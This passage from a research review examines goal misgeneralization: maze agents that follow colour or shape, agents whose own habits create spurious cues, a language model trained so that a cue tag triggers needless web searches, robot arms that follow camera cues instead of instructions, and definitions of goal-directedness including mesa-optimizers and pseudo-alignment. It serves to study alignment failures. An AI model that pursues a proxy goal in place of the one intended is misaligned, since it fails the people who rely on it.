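*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports a related effect in networks trained to label simple inputs. When an easy feature predicted the label better than a difficult one did, the difficult feature became much harder to recover from the network's internal activity, and even a separate network trained to find it often failed.

### Predicting preferences from training

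The researchers explain these patterns with a model called latent policy gradients, which replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training on each goal would change them. The model is meant to predict what an agent will choose in new mazes from only a description of its training.

An object is a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for every feature that it has and a 0 for the others. The ten changing numbers form another list, w. A fixed grid of numbers, S, describes how easily the agent learns to respond to each feature. The value of an object is

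v = φ · Sw

and the probability that the agent goes to an object when it is alone in the maze is e^v / (1 + e^v). A value of 0 gives a probability of one half, and higher values bring it closer to 1.

Training in the model adjusts w step by step to make the agent more likely to reach its current goal. The model also gives a small bonus for keeping the choice uncertain, and a number τ sets the size of this bonus. Without it, the value of the goal would grow forever. With it, learning stops when the value reaches 1/τ. If there is no distractor, each step changes w only in the direction S^Tφ, which contains the features of the goal weighted by how easily the agent learns them. The final result is

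w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖S^Tφ‖²] S^Tφ

where w₀ is the list before training. The fraction is the distance between the goal's present value and its final value, divided by the squared length of S^Tφ.

In an invented example with one colour and one shape, let S have 1 for colour and 2 for shape on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that shape is twice as salient. Let the starting weights be zero and 1/τ be 5. The goal has both features, so φ = (1, 1) and S^Tφ = (1, 2), which has a squared length of 1² + 2² = 5. The goal's value must rise from 0 to 5, so the fraction is 5/5 = 1 and the final weights are (1, 2).

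An object with only the colour now has a value of 1 × 1 = 1, and an object with only the shape has a value of 2 × 2 = 4. Shape is twice as salient but has four times the value, because salience affects both how much the weight changes and how much it counts towards the object's value. If the agent goes to one of the two objects, it chooses the one with the shape with probability 1 / (1 + e^−3), or about 0.95.

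Adding a second training stage reproduces the effects of earlier training. Suppose the agent next trains on an object with the same colour and a new shape, also of salience 2. The colour already gives this object a value of 1, so training only has to add 4. By the same formula, the colour's value rises to 1.8 and the new shape's reaches 3.2, compared with 4 if the agent had trained on the second object alone. The old shape keeps its value of 4 because the second stage does not change it, so the agent would still choose it over the new shape about 69% of the time.

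In the real model, the off-diagonal entries of S allow training on one feature to change the response to another, and the fitted value of 1/τ is about 1.4 instead of 5. The fitted values still account for the difference between the red cross and the red diamond. If the starting weights are set to zero for simplicity, shape contributes about 67% of the value of a red cross but only about 44% of the value of a red diamond.

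The model has 57 fitted parameters shared across all 298 agents. It correctly predicted the favoured object in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% on a stricter measure that excludes runs in which the agent reached neither object. When fitted only to agents with one training goal, it still predicted the choices of agents with two goals far better than chance.

Comparing the full model with simpler versions shows which parts of the training history matter. Each model's score is the average difference between predicted and observed choices, so 0 is a perfect match. Treating every outcome as equally likely scores 0.368, while the full model scored 0.151. A version that considered only the last goal scored 0.204, so earlier goals matter too. A version that included both goals but ignored their order scored 0.153, so order has little effect on most agents, though it has a large effect when the goals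 share a feature.

The main weakness of this experiment is that each agent trained with only one random seed. Averaging over many agents reduces this problem, but the results for single agents, such as the one trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross, could partly reflect chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's work shows how much results can vary with the seed alone.

### Why colour wins in one maze and shape in another

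The three experiments differ in their objects, images and networks, and any of these differences could affect which feature an agent follows.

| Experiment | Training goal | Size of object in the agent's image | Network | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | yellow line | a few pixels at most in the largest mazes | residual | colour |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | mostly yellow, red or white lines | about 13 by 13 pixels | residual | colour channel, varying with the seed |
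| The 2026 experiment | black, red and blue objects of four shapes | 16 by 16 pixels | plain convolutional | usually shape |

Image size may explain part of the original result, because an object of one to four pixels still has a colour but almost no recognizable shape. Size does not explain the results from the simplified maze, where the shapes were easy to make out.

The choice of colours probably matters more. Yellow appears in two channels, so a red or green test line removes the object from one channel and leaves it in the other. The 2026 experiment used black along with red, blue and green, each of which is confined to one channel. The effect of a colour also depends on the background. If the open squares of that maze were white, red, blue and black objects would all look dark in the green channel. An agent could then recognize a cross in any of these colours from that channel alone,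 which would look like a preference for shape. The experiment did not test this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's method of changing the background could.

The paper on the 2026 experiment offers a different explanation, that convolutional networks have a built-in tendency to favour shape. It cites two studies of image recognition in support. One of them, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), tested whether networks matched an object to another of the same shape or to one of the same colour. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and one of them chose the shape match 68% of the time on a set of controlled pictures. The strength of this tendency varied between 15 networks that differed only in their random seeds, even though they classified photographs equally well.

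The other study gives the explanation less support. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) produced networks that matched objects by shape, but had trained them on categories defined by shape. When they defined the categories by colour, the networks learned to match by colour, and from fewer examples. A small convolutional network needed six examples of each of eight categories to acquire a clear preference for shape, but only three examples of each of two categories to acquire one for colour. Feinman and Lake explain that a network can identify a colour from a single pixel but must combine information from many pixels to identify a shape.

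Training data also strongly affected which feature a reinforcement learning agent followed. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to walk up to the object that a word described in a simulated room. They also taught it made-up words, each always paired with one colour and one shape, then tested which feature it had attached to the word. An agent that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words chose by colour, while one that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words chose by shape. Hill and colleagues conclude that the preference for shape in ImageNet networks probably comes from the labels, most of which depend on shape, and not from the convolutional design.

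Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion using images with reversed brightness, which change an object's colours but keep its shape. Networks that did equally well on normal images could differ greatly on the reversed ones. If convolutional networks generally preferred shape, such large differences would be surprising.

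Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained three kinds of network on simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on drawings where these features predicted different labels. Across ten random starting points, all three kinds relied mainly on colour, and two of them ignored the other features almost entirely. Scimeca and colleagues argue that rules based on colour are simpler, and that many more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones.

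This fits the yellow gem but not the agent that preferred crosses to red objects. Network design does not explain the conflicting results either. Langosco and colleagues used a residual network, which has extra connections that carry information around some of its layers, while the 2026 agents had a plain convolutional network. In one experiment, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that residual networks represented shape more strongly than colour, while plain convolutional networks represented colour more strongly. If that carried over to the mazes, the residual agents should have followed shape and the plain ones colour, but the opposite happened.

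The particular colours, shapes and backgrounds therefore seem to explain which feature an agent follows better than a general preference of the network does. The 2026 results also support this, since the same network and training method produced one agent that followed the shape of a cross and another that followed the colour of a diamond. A direct test would train both kinds of network on both sets of objects, with many seeds for each combination, but none of these experiments did that.

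### What consistent choices show

The Elo scores show that most of an agent's choices fit a single ranking. If the agent usually chooses crosses over rings and rings over circles, it will usually choose crosses over circles. The ranking also covers colours and shapes the agent never met in training, and it holds in newly generated mazes that each require a different route. So the agent is not moving at random or using a separate memorized response for each pair, and its failure to reach some objects is not just a general loss of skill. The preferred objects are therefore targets in the sense used for CoinRun.

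Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute one agent's inconsistent colour preferences to chance. Agent-6406 preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, but each preference was within five percentage points of an even split. An agent with no preferences would produce such a cycle among three objects a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of results are cycles.

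A consistent ranking does not show how the agent produces it. Suppose a network had a single detector that responded strongly to crosses, less to rings and hardly at all to circles, and the agent always moved towards whatever caused the strongest response. Its choices would be consistent even if the network had no representation of a goal and never compared the outcomes of different actions. The latent policy gradient model has a similar structure, since it adds up a value for each feature and chooses between the totals. The model predicts the agent's choices well, but this does not show that the network calculates such a sum.

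The ranking also does not show which feature the agent responds to. "Prefers crosses" is the researchers' description, and the network may be detecting something narrower, such as two dark strokes that meet at an angle. Agents that relied on the green channel also chose consistently, and "prefers yellow" would have described their choices well until researchers tested them with a green line. Consistent choices make it reasonable to say that an agent favours some objects over others, but whether that counts as having an objective depends on how one defines a goal.

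## Cues that change an agent's actions without being its destination

The maze agents treated their preferred objects as targets. Other agents use a cue only as a trigger, such as a timer in the corner of the screen that determines when the agent jumps. These agents also fail when a correlation from training breaks, so a failure alone does not show that an agent was heading for the wrong target.

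### How an agent's habits create a spurious cue

In CoinRun, the level generator created the spurious correlation by putting the coin beside the wall. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) showed in *Bad Habits* that an agent can also create one through its own behaviour. They call this policy confounding, and their main example is a small grid world, the Frozen T-Maze.

At the first cell, the agent receives a green or purple signal. It then has to travel right and enter the goal of the same colour. The reward is 1 for the correct goal, -1 for the wrong one, and -0.1 for each step. The agent observes its location at each step but receives the signal only at the start. Its network also takes in the last ten observations, so the signal remains available later in the maze.

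Early in training, the agent wanders and can reach any cell after either signal. Its location doesn't indicate the correct goal, so it has to use the signal to choose between the goals. With practice, it settles on one short route for each signal, moving up after green and down after purple. The agent's first move, and nothing else in the maze, now links each path to a goal, so the agent can choose the correct goal from its location alone.

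Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slide from one path to the other. Performance on the ice rose at first, then fell as the agents committed to their routes. Agents that slid onto the other path could no longer choose the correct goal.

The ice might have disoriented the agents, so the researchers also tested the signal directly. They took the observations an agent had at each cell, swapped green for purple in the remembered signal and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap strongly affected the probabilities at the upper right of the maze, but after 100,000 steps it affected them only at the start. The agent had learned to use the signal late in the maze and then stopped using it there.

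The swap shows that the signal triggers the agent's first move. The signal has no location in the maze, so the agent could not travel to it. The agent's own location triggers the later moves. An agent heading for the green goal would have gone to it from the other path after sliding, but these agents did not reliably do so.

### Information that is sufficient under one policy

Suau and colleagues define the problem in terms of a state representation, the part of the available information that the agent keeps. A representation is Markov if it is enough to predict the next reward and the next representation, whatever the agent does and wherever it is. In the Frozen T-Maze, a Markov representation must include both the initial signal and the current location.

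A weaker condition applies to a single policy, written π. A representation is π-Markov if it allows the same predictions in the states that π visits, for the actions that π takes. Once the agent has settled on its two routes, location alone is π-Markov from the first step onwards. The difference appears if someone places the agent at the green goal by force, which the notation do(·) expresses:

R(location = green goal) = +1

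R(do(location = green goal)) = +1 or −1

In the first line, the signal must have been green because the agent arrived by its usual route, while in the second it could have been either colour. A policy confounds a representation when predictions made under the policy differ in this way from predictions made after an intervention. Suau and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a minimal Markov representation would need a variable that the policy makes unnecessary.

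PPO is especially vulnerable because it trains only on what its current policy experiences. DQN, which also learns from stored experience, performed optimally in the changed versions of all three grid worlds. When the researchers cut its store in the Frozen T-Maze from 100,000 experiences to the latest 10,000, its performance on the ice declined too. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in that maze, but random actions were not enough in Key2Door, another of the grid worlds.

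### Giving more weight to rare mistakes

Suau (2025) argues in *Breaking Habits* that the advantage, which PPO usually trains on, should weaken these habits. The advantage is the difference between how well an action turns out and what the critic predicted. Suau compared training on the advantage with training on the return, the total reward that follows an action.

In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key at the left end of a corridor and open a door at the right end. It always starts near the key in training, so it nearly always has the key by the time it reaches the door. In the changed version, it starts beside the door without the key. An agent that learned to move right whenever it is near the door will fail.

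If the agent's representation contains only its location, the advantage of an action a in the full state s is

A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | location)] × [Q(s, a) − Q̃]

Here P is the share of visits to that location in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. Q is the expected return of doing so, and Q̃ is the average return of all other state-action combinations at the same location. The first factor makes the advantage smaller for common combinations and larger for rare ones. Suau calculated the values for moving right from the location beside the door.

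| Probability of choosing the best action | Probability of having the key at that location | Return with key / without | Advantage with key / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 1 / 0 | 0.305 / −0.695 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 1 / 0 | 0.006 / −0.994 |

In the first row, the agent has the key and moves right in 0.832 × 0.5 = 41.6% of visits. The other combinations have an average return of about 0.477, so the advantage is 0.584 × 0.523, or about 0.305. Training on returns strengthens "move right" every time the agent has the key but doesn't discourage it when the key is missing. Training on advantages barely strengthens it in the routine case where the agent has the key, and strongly discourages it in the rare case where the key is missing.

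PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and changed versions of all three grid worlds, while those trained on returns did poorly in the changed ones. Suau suspects that PPO failed in the earlier experiments because of a common implementation detail that rescales the advantages in each batch of experience, which removes the extra weight on rare cases. Agents trained with this rescaling again failed in the changed version of Key2Door.

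The extra weight cannot help if the mistake never occurs in training, and in the second row the agent arrives without the key in at most about one visit in a thousand. With unlimited data, training on advantages and training on returns would change the policy in the same way on average, so any benefit depends on learning from limited samples. In the Frozen T-Maze, the result may have another explanation. The agents trained on advantages kept using many different routes, so their location never became a reliable substitute for the signal. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments.

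### Timers and scoreboards

An agent that always starts in the same place and makes the same moves will reach each point in a level at the same time, so it can use a clock instead of its surroundings to choose its actions. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence of this in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. They rewarded agents for horizontal progress through 47 training levels. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard, as well as background clouds that scroll past as the character runs.

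The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the full training score of 5,000. This shows that the scoreboard contains enough information to play the training levels, but not that an agent that sees the whole screen would rely on it. Agents trained with the scoreboard blacked out provide better evidence of that. Blacking it out raised the average score on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, while scores typically varied by about 40 between runs. The scoreboard therefore did some harm, but even agents trained without it scored far lower on new levels than on training levels.

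The scoreboard is a trigger. It stays in the corner of the screen, where the character cannot go, and the agent that saw only the scoreboard had no other visible object to head for. The clouds are probably triggers too, though Song and colleagues did not test them separately.

Watching an agent play under training conditions may not reveal such a cue. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes agents trained to imitate an expert in three Atari games, with added pixels that hinted at the expert's choice. A control group had random values in those pixels. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by their play, although saliency maps showed a clear difference. A more direct way to find a trigger is to change only the cue.

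### A tag that sets off a web search

Yang and colleagues used this method in their experiment with the irrelevant tag. They trained a language model on 500 factual questions, which a web search helps answer, and 500 mathematics problems suited to a Python interpreter. They rewarded the model for a correct final answer. In each training run, they added one cue to every question of one of the two kinds.

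They define a spurious tool choice by two conditions. Let x be the question, a the cue and T the tool:

π(T | x, a) ≫ π(T | x)

P(correct | x, T) ≤ P(correct | x, a different choice)

The first condition is that the cue makes the model much more likely to use the tool, and the second is that using the tool doesn't improve its chance of answering correctly. Using the tool need not do any harm, because a model can search the web, ignore the results and still answer correctly. A reward for the final answer doesn't discourage such a search.

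Yang and colleagues measured the effect as the difference in tool-use rates between two versions of each test question, one with the cue and one without. The strongest cue was a tag resembling an entry in a web index, which triggered searches on school arithmetic and also raised searches on harder mathematics by 19.9 percentage points. Accuracy on the arithmetic was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so checking only the answers would hardly have revealed the problem.

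Cues that suggested programming did not have a similar effect when attached to the mathematics problems. The researchers then swapped the two kinds of cue.

| Cue suggests | Questions with the cue in training | Largest increase in unnecessary tool use |
|---|---|---|
| searching | factual | 39.2 points (searches) |
| programming | factual | 3.5 points (searches) |
| programming | mathematical | 5.2 points (Python) |
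| searching | mathematical | 2.2 points (Python) |

The programming cues raised Python use by up to 5.3 points even in models trained without them, so the 5.2 points in the third row are not evidence of a learned association.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the model had learned each task. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude that an agent associates a cue with a tool only if it already uses that tool reliably. The second row shows that the association also depends on the cue's meaning.

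This conclusion is based on one tool the model learned to use well and one it did not, with a single training run per condition. Any other difference between web searches and Python could explain the result. It would be a better test to train the model until it also improved at mathematics, then test the programming cues again.

The effect was smaller when the correlation was weaker. Another cue, an instruction to put the answer between tags, increased searches on the harder mathematics by 21.7 points when it appeared only with factual questions. The increase was 11.7 points when 80% of the questions with the cue were factual, and zero at 70%. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary also nearly eliminated the effect.

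The paired questions confirm that the cue triggers web searches. They also show that the model does not pursue searches for their own sake, since it rarely searched on the arithmetic problems without the label.

### Robot arms that carry out the wrong task

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and a written instruction. All the robot policies discussed here learned by imitation, so they show how a cue can override an instruction but not what reinforcement learning produces.

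*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recordings from many projects. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three instead picked up a Coke can, which was a task from a different part of the collection. Each project has its own cameras, rooms and tasks, so a policy can often identify the task from how the scene looks.

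Xing and colleagues use normalized mutual information to measure how closely an irrelevant factor, such as the camera view, goes with a relevant one, such as the object. It is 0 when the factors are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large sets of recordings that have no views or objects in common, it equals

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of views and objects within the two sets, measured in bits of entropy. With one view and one object in each set, C is 0 and the measure is 1. In an invented example with four equally common views in each set and still one object, C is 2 + 2 = 4 and the measure falls to 0.5.

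But each view in that example still goes with only one object, so a policy could follow the view as reliably as before. The formula therefore does not explain why a greater variety of views weakened the shortcut in the researchers' simulations. Yet when the researchers increased the number of views from two to ten by giving each task its own view, one model's success in new combinations of view and task fell to zero.

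Xing and colleagues trained a policy called π0 on a real robot arm to do two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position. When they gave the policy the instruction for one task but used the other task's camera position, it succeeded only 20% of the time and often did the task normally filmed from that position. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. The shortcut disappeared and success rose to 75%, even though the new recordings did not show either original object from the other task's camera position.

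Gerigk and colleagues used the same kind of crossed test with other cues. In one simulation, the arm had to place a cube on a mat to its left or right, and the background during training had been brown for one task and white for the other. When the background and the instruction conflicted, most of the models followed the background every time. SmolVLA never did, but it completed the requested task only 5% of the time, so not following the background did not mean that it could follow the instruction. On a real robot, SmolVLA did follow the cues in 27.5% of trials when both the cup's colour and a blue towel in the background pointed to the wrong task.

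The crossed tests show that the background, like the camera angle, determines which task the arm attempts. Training can stop a cue from having this effect without removing it from the network. After Gerigk and colleagues changed the training to make visual signs of the task less stable, π0 no longer followed the camera angle, but they could still detect the task from its processed images.

### A remembered place

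A policy that reaches for an object from an old task is harder to classify. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave robot policies new instructions in scenes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The policies often carried out the task they had been trained on in that scene instead. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded in 69.1% of the original tasks with no instruction, compared with 97.1% with one. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

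When Fang and colleagues removed the object of the practised task from the scene, average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. They describe the old object as a visual attractor, which would make it a target. But removing it also changes how the scene looks, which could equally weaken a cue that merely triggers the practised movement. Moving the object distinguishes the two explanations, because an arm heading for the object should follow it.

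Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ran this test on six policies using *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a version of the benchmark with altered positions and tasks. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five policies almost always went to the requested object's training position, where the other object now lay. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the requested object in 42 of 200 trials. So in most trials the requested object was not the target.

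The researchers then left the objects in place and asked for a different one. Three policies, including SmolVLA, went to the location from the scene's original task. The other three usually went to where the newly requested object had been in training. The scene therefore triggers the behavior of the first three policies, while the instruction triggers that of the others.

Zhang and colleagues separated two effects of the instruction in π0.5 by blocking connections inside the network. One route carries the instruction through the image, where it helps to locate the named object, and the other carries it directly to the part that produces movements. By a stricter count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0. Blocking the direct route, which had been sending the arm back to the object's old place, raised it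 to 64.

If the arm takes varying routes to the remembered place, that place could be a target. Alternatively, the policy might replay a familiar movement that happens to end there. Some of the behaviour still depends on what the camera shows. A policy called π0-FAST reached 80% of objects that had moved less than 20 centimetres but only 3% of those that had moved more than 30. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a familiar movement brings the arm near the remembered place and that the policy then uses visual feedback to make small corrections.

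Changing the arm's starting pose would help to show whether the arm is replaying a movement or heading for a particular place, since a replayed movement would then end somewhere else. Existing tests with changed poses measure success at the original tasks. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that OpenVLA succeeded in 3.5% of them and OpenVLA-OFT in 31.9%. These low rates are consistent with replayed movements, although an arm can also reach the right place and fail to grasp the object. The newer policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 96.2%, so imitation can produce a policy that compensates for a new starting pose. None of these experiments changed the starting pose and moved the object in the same trial. If the arm still went to the object's old place from many different poses, it would be treating that place as a target.

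## Definitions that separate pursuing a wrong goal from other failures

A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin and a robot arm that reaches for an object's old location both fail, but it is not obvious that either is pursuing a wrong goal. Researchers have proposed several definitions of pursuing a wrong goal, which do not always agree. Three cases show the differences: the CoinRun agent, called the runner here; an image classifier that tends to call a skin lesion malignant when there is a ruler in the photograph; and a policy that has memorized one route through a maze and gets lost anywhere else.

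### Reward-seekers against fixed rules

Langosco and colleagues took their formal definition from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which compares two ways of explaining what a system does. An "agent" acts to maximize some reward, while a "device" follows a fixed rule that maps observations to actions. The observer determines which kind of explanation gives the observed actions the higher probability, without looking inside the system.

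Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions in one episode. The two probabilities are

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The sum for agents runs over every reward R the observer considers, and the sum for devices runs over every fixed policy d. The weight η is a prior that measures how plausible the observer found each candidate beforehand. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward in the changed environment and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over its trajectories. Bayes' rule then gives the rewards that best explain the behaviour.

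In an invented example, a system that can move up, down, left or right moves right ten times to the end of a dead-end corridor. Orseau and colleagues assume that a reward-seeker takes the best action with some fixed reliability, and that the observer starts with no opinion about what that reliability is. Each good move raises the probability the observer gives to the next one, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and up to 10/11, and the product of these probabilities is 1/11. The device explanation is a rule for what to do when the next square is empty. The observer doesn't know which of the four moves the rule prescribes, so the probabilities start lower, at 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6, and end at 10/13. Their product is 1/286.

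The observer still has to multiply the reward-seeker's probability by the prior for its goal. If the end of the corridor is one of four possible goals, the result is 1/44, which is 6.5 times the device's probability. If any of 400 squares could be the goal, the result is about 1/4,400, and the device's probability is about 15 times as high. The system made the same ten moves in both cases, and only the observer's list of possible goals changed.

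In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, the possible goals were four coloured balloons in a small grid. A system that went straight to a balloon counted as an agent, and so did one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The definition therefore tolerates considerable inefficiency. Systems that ran in circles or followed the walls counted as devices. The list of possible goals did not include avoiding walls, though Orseau and colleagues remark that an observer may be tempted to say the wall-follower wants to do this.

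### The gridworld calculation

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a 20-by-20 grid. They wrote scripts that produced four kinds of behaviour, rather than training networks. In the misgeneralizing trajectories, the system takes the shortest path from a random start to the square where the goal used to be. In the capability failures, the system starts away from the one path it has memorized and moves at random for 50 steps. If it crosses the memorized path, it follows that path to the end.

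The list of rewards included one for each accessible square, worth 1 on that square and 0 elsewhere. The devices' only inputs were their last move and the type of square in front of them. The scores below are negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Score as an agent | Score as a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
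| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Has memorized a path and starts elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

With equal priors for agents and devices, the probability of being an agent is 1 / (1 + e^(a − d)), where a is the agent score and d is the device score. For the misgeneralizing behaviour, the gap of 15.9 makes the agent explanation about 8 million times as probable as the device explanation. For the capability failure, the rounded scores give 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.047. The published value of 0.0674 corresponds to a gap of about 2.6 instead of 3, a difference that rounding can explain.

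The capability failure's scores should be read differently from the others because neither explanation predicts the behaviour better than chance. Guessing at random among four moves for 50 steps would score 50 × ln 4, or 69.3. The device score is almost exactly that, and the agent score is slightly worse. The verdict "not an agent" is reasonable, but the calculation did not find a fixed rule that the system follows.

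A system following a memorized route would also pass as goal-seeking if it started from its usual place, because it would take the shortest path to the goal, as a real goal-seeker would. No rule on the list describes this route, because these devices do not receive their own position as input. Even devices that did would explain a long route poorly, because the observer would have to learn a separate move for every square. The definition identifies the memorized route only because the test changes the starting point.

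### A list of places contains no directions

The verdict on the runner depends on the list of rewards in the same way. A reward for every step to the right explains why it runs through the permeable wall, but a list that contains only rewards for reaching particular squares leaves that reward out. Each square the runner passes is evidence against that square being its goal.

The rule "move right, and jump if something is in the way" also predicts the run. The runner could therefore be classified as a device if the list of candidate rewards contains only places, and as an agent if the list includes directions. Adding "move right" to the list doesn't guarantee that the runner will be classified as an agent, since on flat ground the reward and the rule lead to the same moves. The reward becomes the better explanation as the obstacles become more varied, because a rule has to specify the right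 response to each one.

Orseau and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo's policy network, which can play the board game Go at a high level by reacting to each position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the description "it wants to win" is short. On their account, a purely reactive system can therefore be a clear case of an agent.

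Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over rewards is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They did not do the calculation for CoinRun and considered it enough to show that a plausible proxy goal exists. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that *Agents and Devices* used only small gridworlds. The formula makes the judgement about CoinRun precise, but researchers still make that judgement by watching the agent and proposing a goal.

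### A task the behaviour can be viewed as solving

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without priors or rewards, so that it applies to any learning system. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing some task well in a given setting, without further training. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Goal misgeneralization occurs when three conditions hold in the test setting:

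- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal

They say explicitly that the model need not represent the goal internally or have a desire to pursue it.

This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Taking this stance means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that a system we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and desires, whatever its inner workings.

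*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains that Dennett requires the stance to be necessary for reliable and extensive prediction. This is his answer to the standard objection that the stance also works for a lectern, since one can predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to. Physics predicts this just as well. Orseau and colleagues built this comparison into their formula, which compares every goal with fixed rules. Shah and colleagues instead look for examples where the model comes close to the best possible score on some nontrivial task, without considering a competing explanation. They leave the reader to judge what is trivial.

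Their main example is an agent that must visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, an expert that visited them correctly often accompanied the agent, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its own past rewards. It still moved skilfully around the obstacles and followed its partner well. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure.

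Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues require that the model be capable of the intended task. They added this requirement because they regard a model that cannot do what its designers want as a capability failure, even if it does something else competently. The CoinRun experiments do not establish whether the runner meets this requirement. Agents trained with varied coin positions learned to collect coins, but this does not show that a little tuning would turn the original runner into a coin collector. That seems likely, because the runner can already jump and avoid monsters, but it would have to learn to respond to the coin.

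Shah and colleagues' definition allows several goals to fit the same behaviour. With a solid wall, "move right" and "reach the end of the level" both describe a task that the runner performs well. The definition is also a yes-or-no test, which is awkward when behaviour lies in between. In another of their games, agents collect apples for reward and pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained only on short episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. But they collected fewer than an agent that always preferred shields would, and Shah and colleagues place the agents' goal in the middle of a spectrum.

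### A search with an objective inside

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a stricter definition. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is itself an optimizer in this sense, since it searches for good network weights. If the trained network also carries out such a search, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective.

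Hubinger and colleagues give a bottle cap as a counterexample. It keeps water in the bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that. Similarly, training can produce a network that reliably brings about some result without containing any objective. They write that image classifiers are, in general, not optimizers.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the mesa-objective, which a learned optimizer pursues internally, from the behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from the system's actions. Even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap, so having one means little by itself. Langosco and colleagues use the same term for the goal an agent appears to pursue in changed levels. The CoinRun agent's "behavioural objective" therefore describes its conduct and leaves open whether the network contains an objective.

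Hubinger and colleagues give an example that closely resembles the maze experiments. An agent gets a reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. In a later maze with blue doors and red objects, it might go to either. If it is a mesa-optimizer and goes to the red objects, they call it pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not elsewhere. If it has only learned to step towards red, it would behave the same way but have no mesa-objective.

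Both papers that define goal misgeneralization say that it can occur without mesa-optimization. Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues treat the two as distinct. This is more accurate because a mesa-optimizer could search for the best way to achieve exactly the intended goal. They add that under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization, misaligned mesa-optimization might coincide with goal misgeneralization.

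The definitions disagree about the AlphaGo policy network. Orseau and colleagues use it as an example of a system that strongly invites the intentional stance, while Hubinger and colleagues' definition would exclude it unless its own layers carry out a search. Hubinger and colleagues use the stricter definition because an optimizer computes its actions from its objective, so they expect it to pursue that objective more consistently in new conditions. But they also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective, so even a network shown to contain no search could still pursue one consistently.

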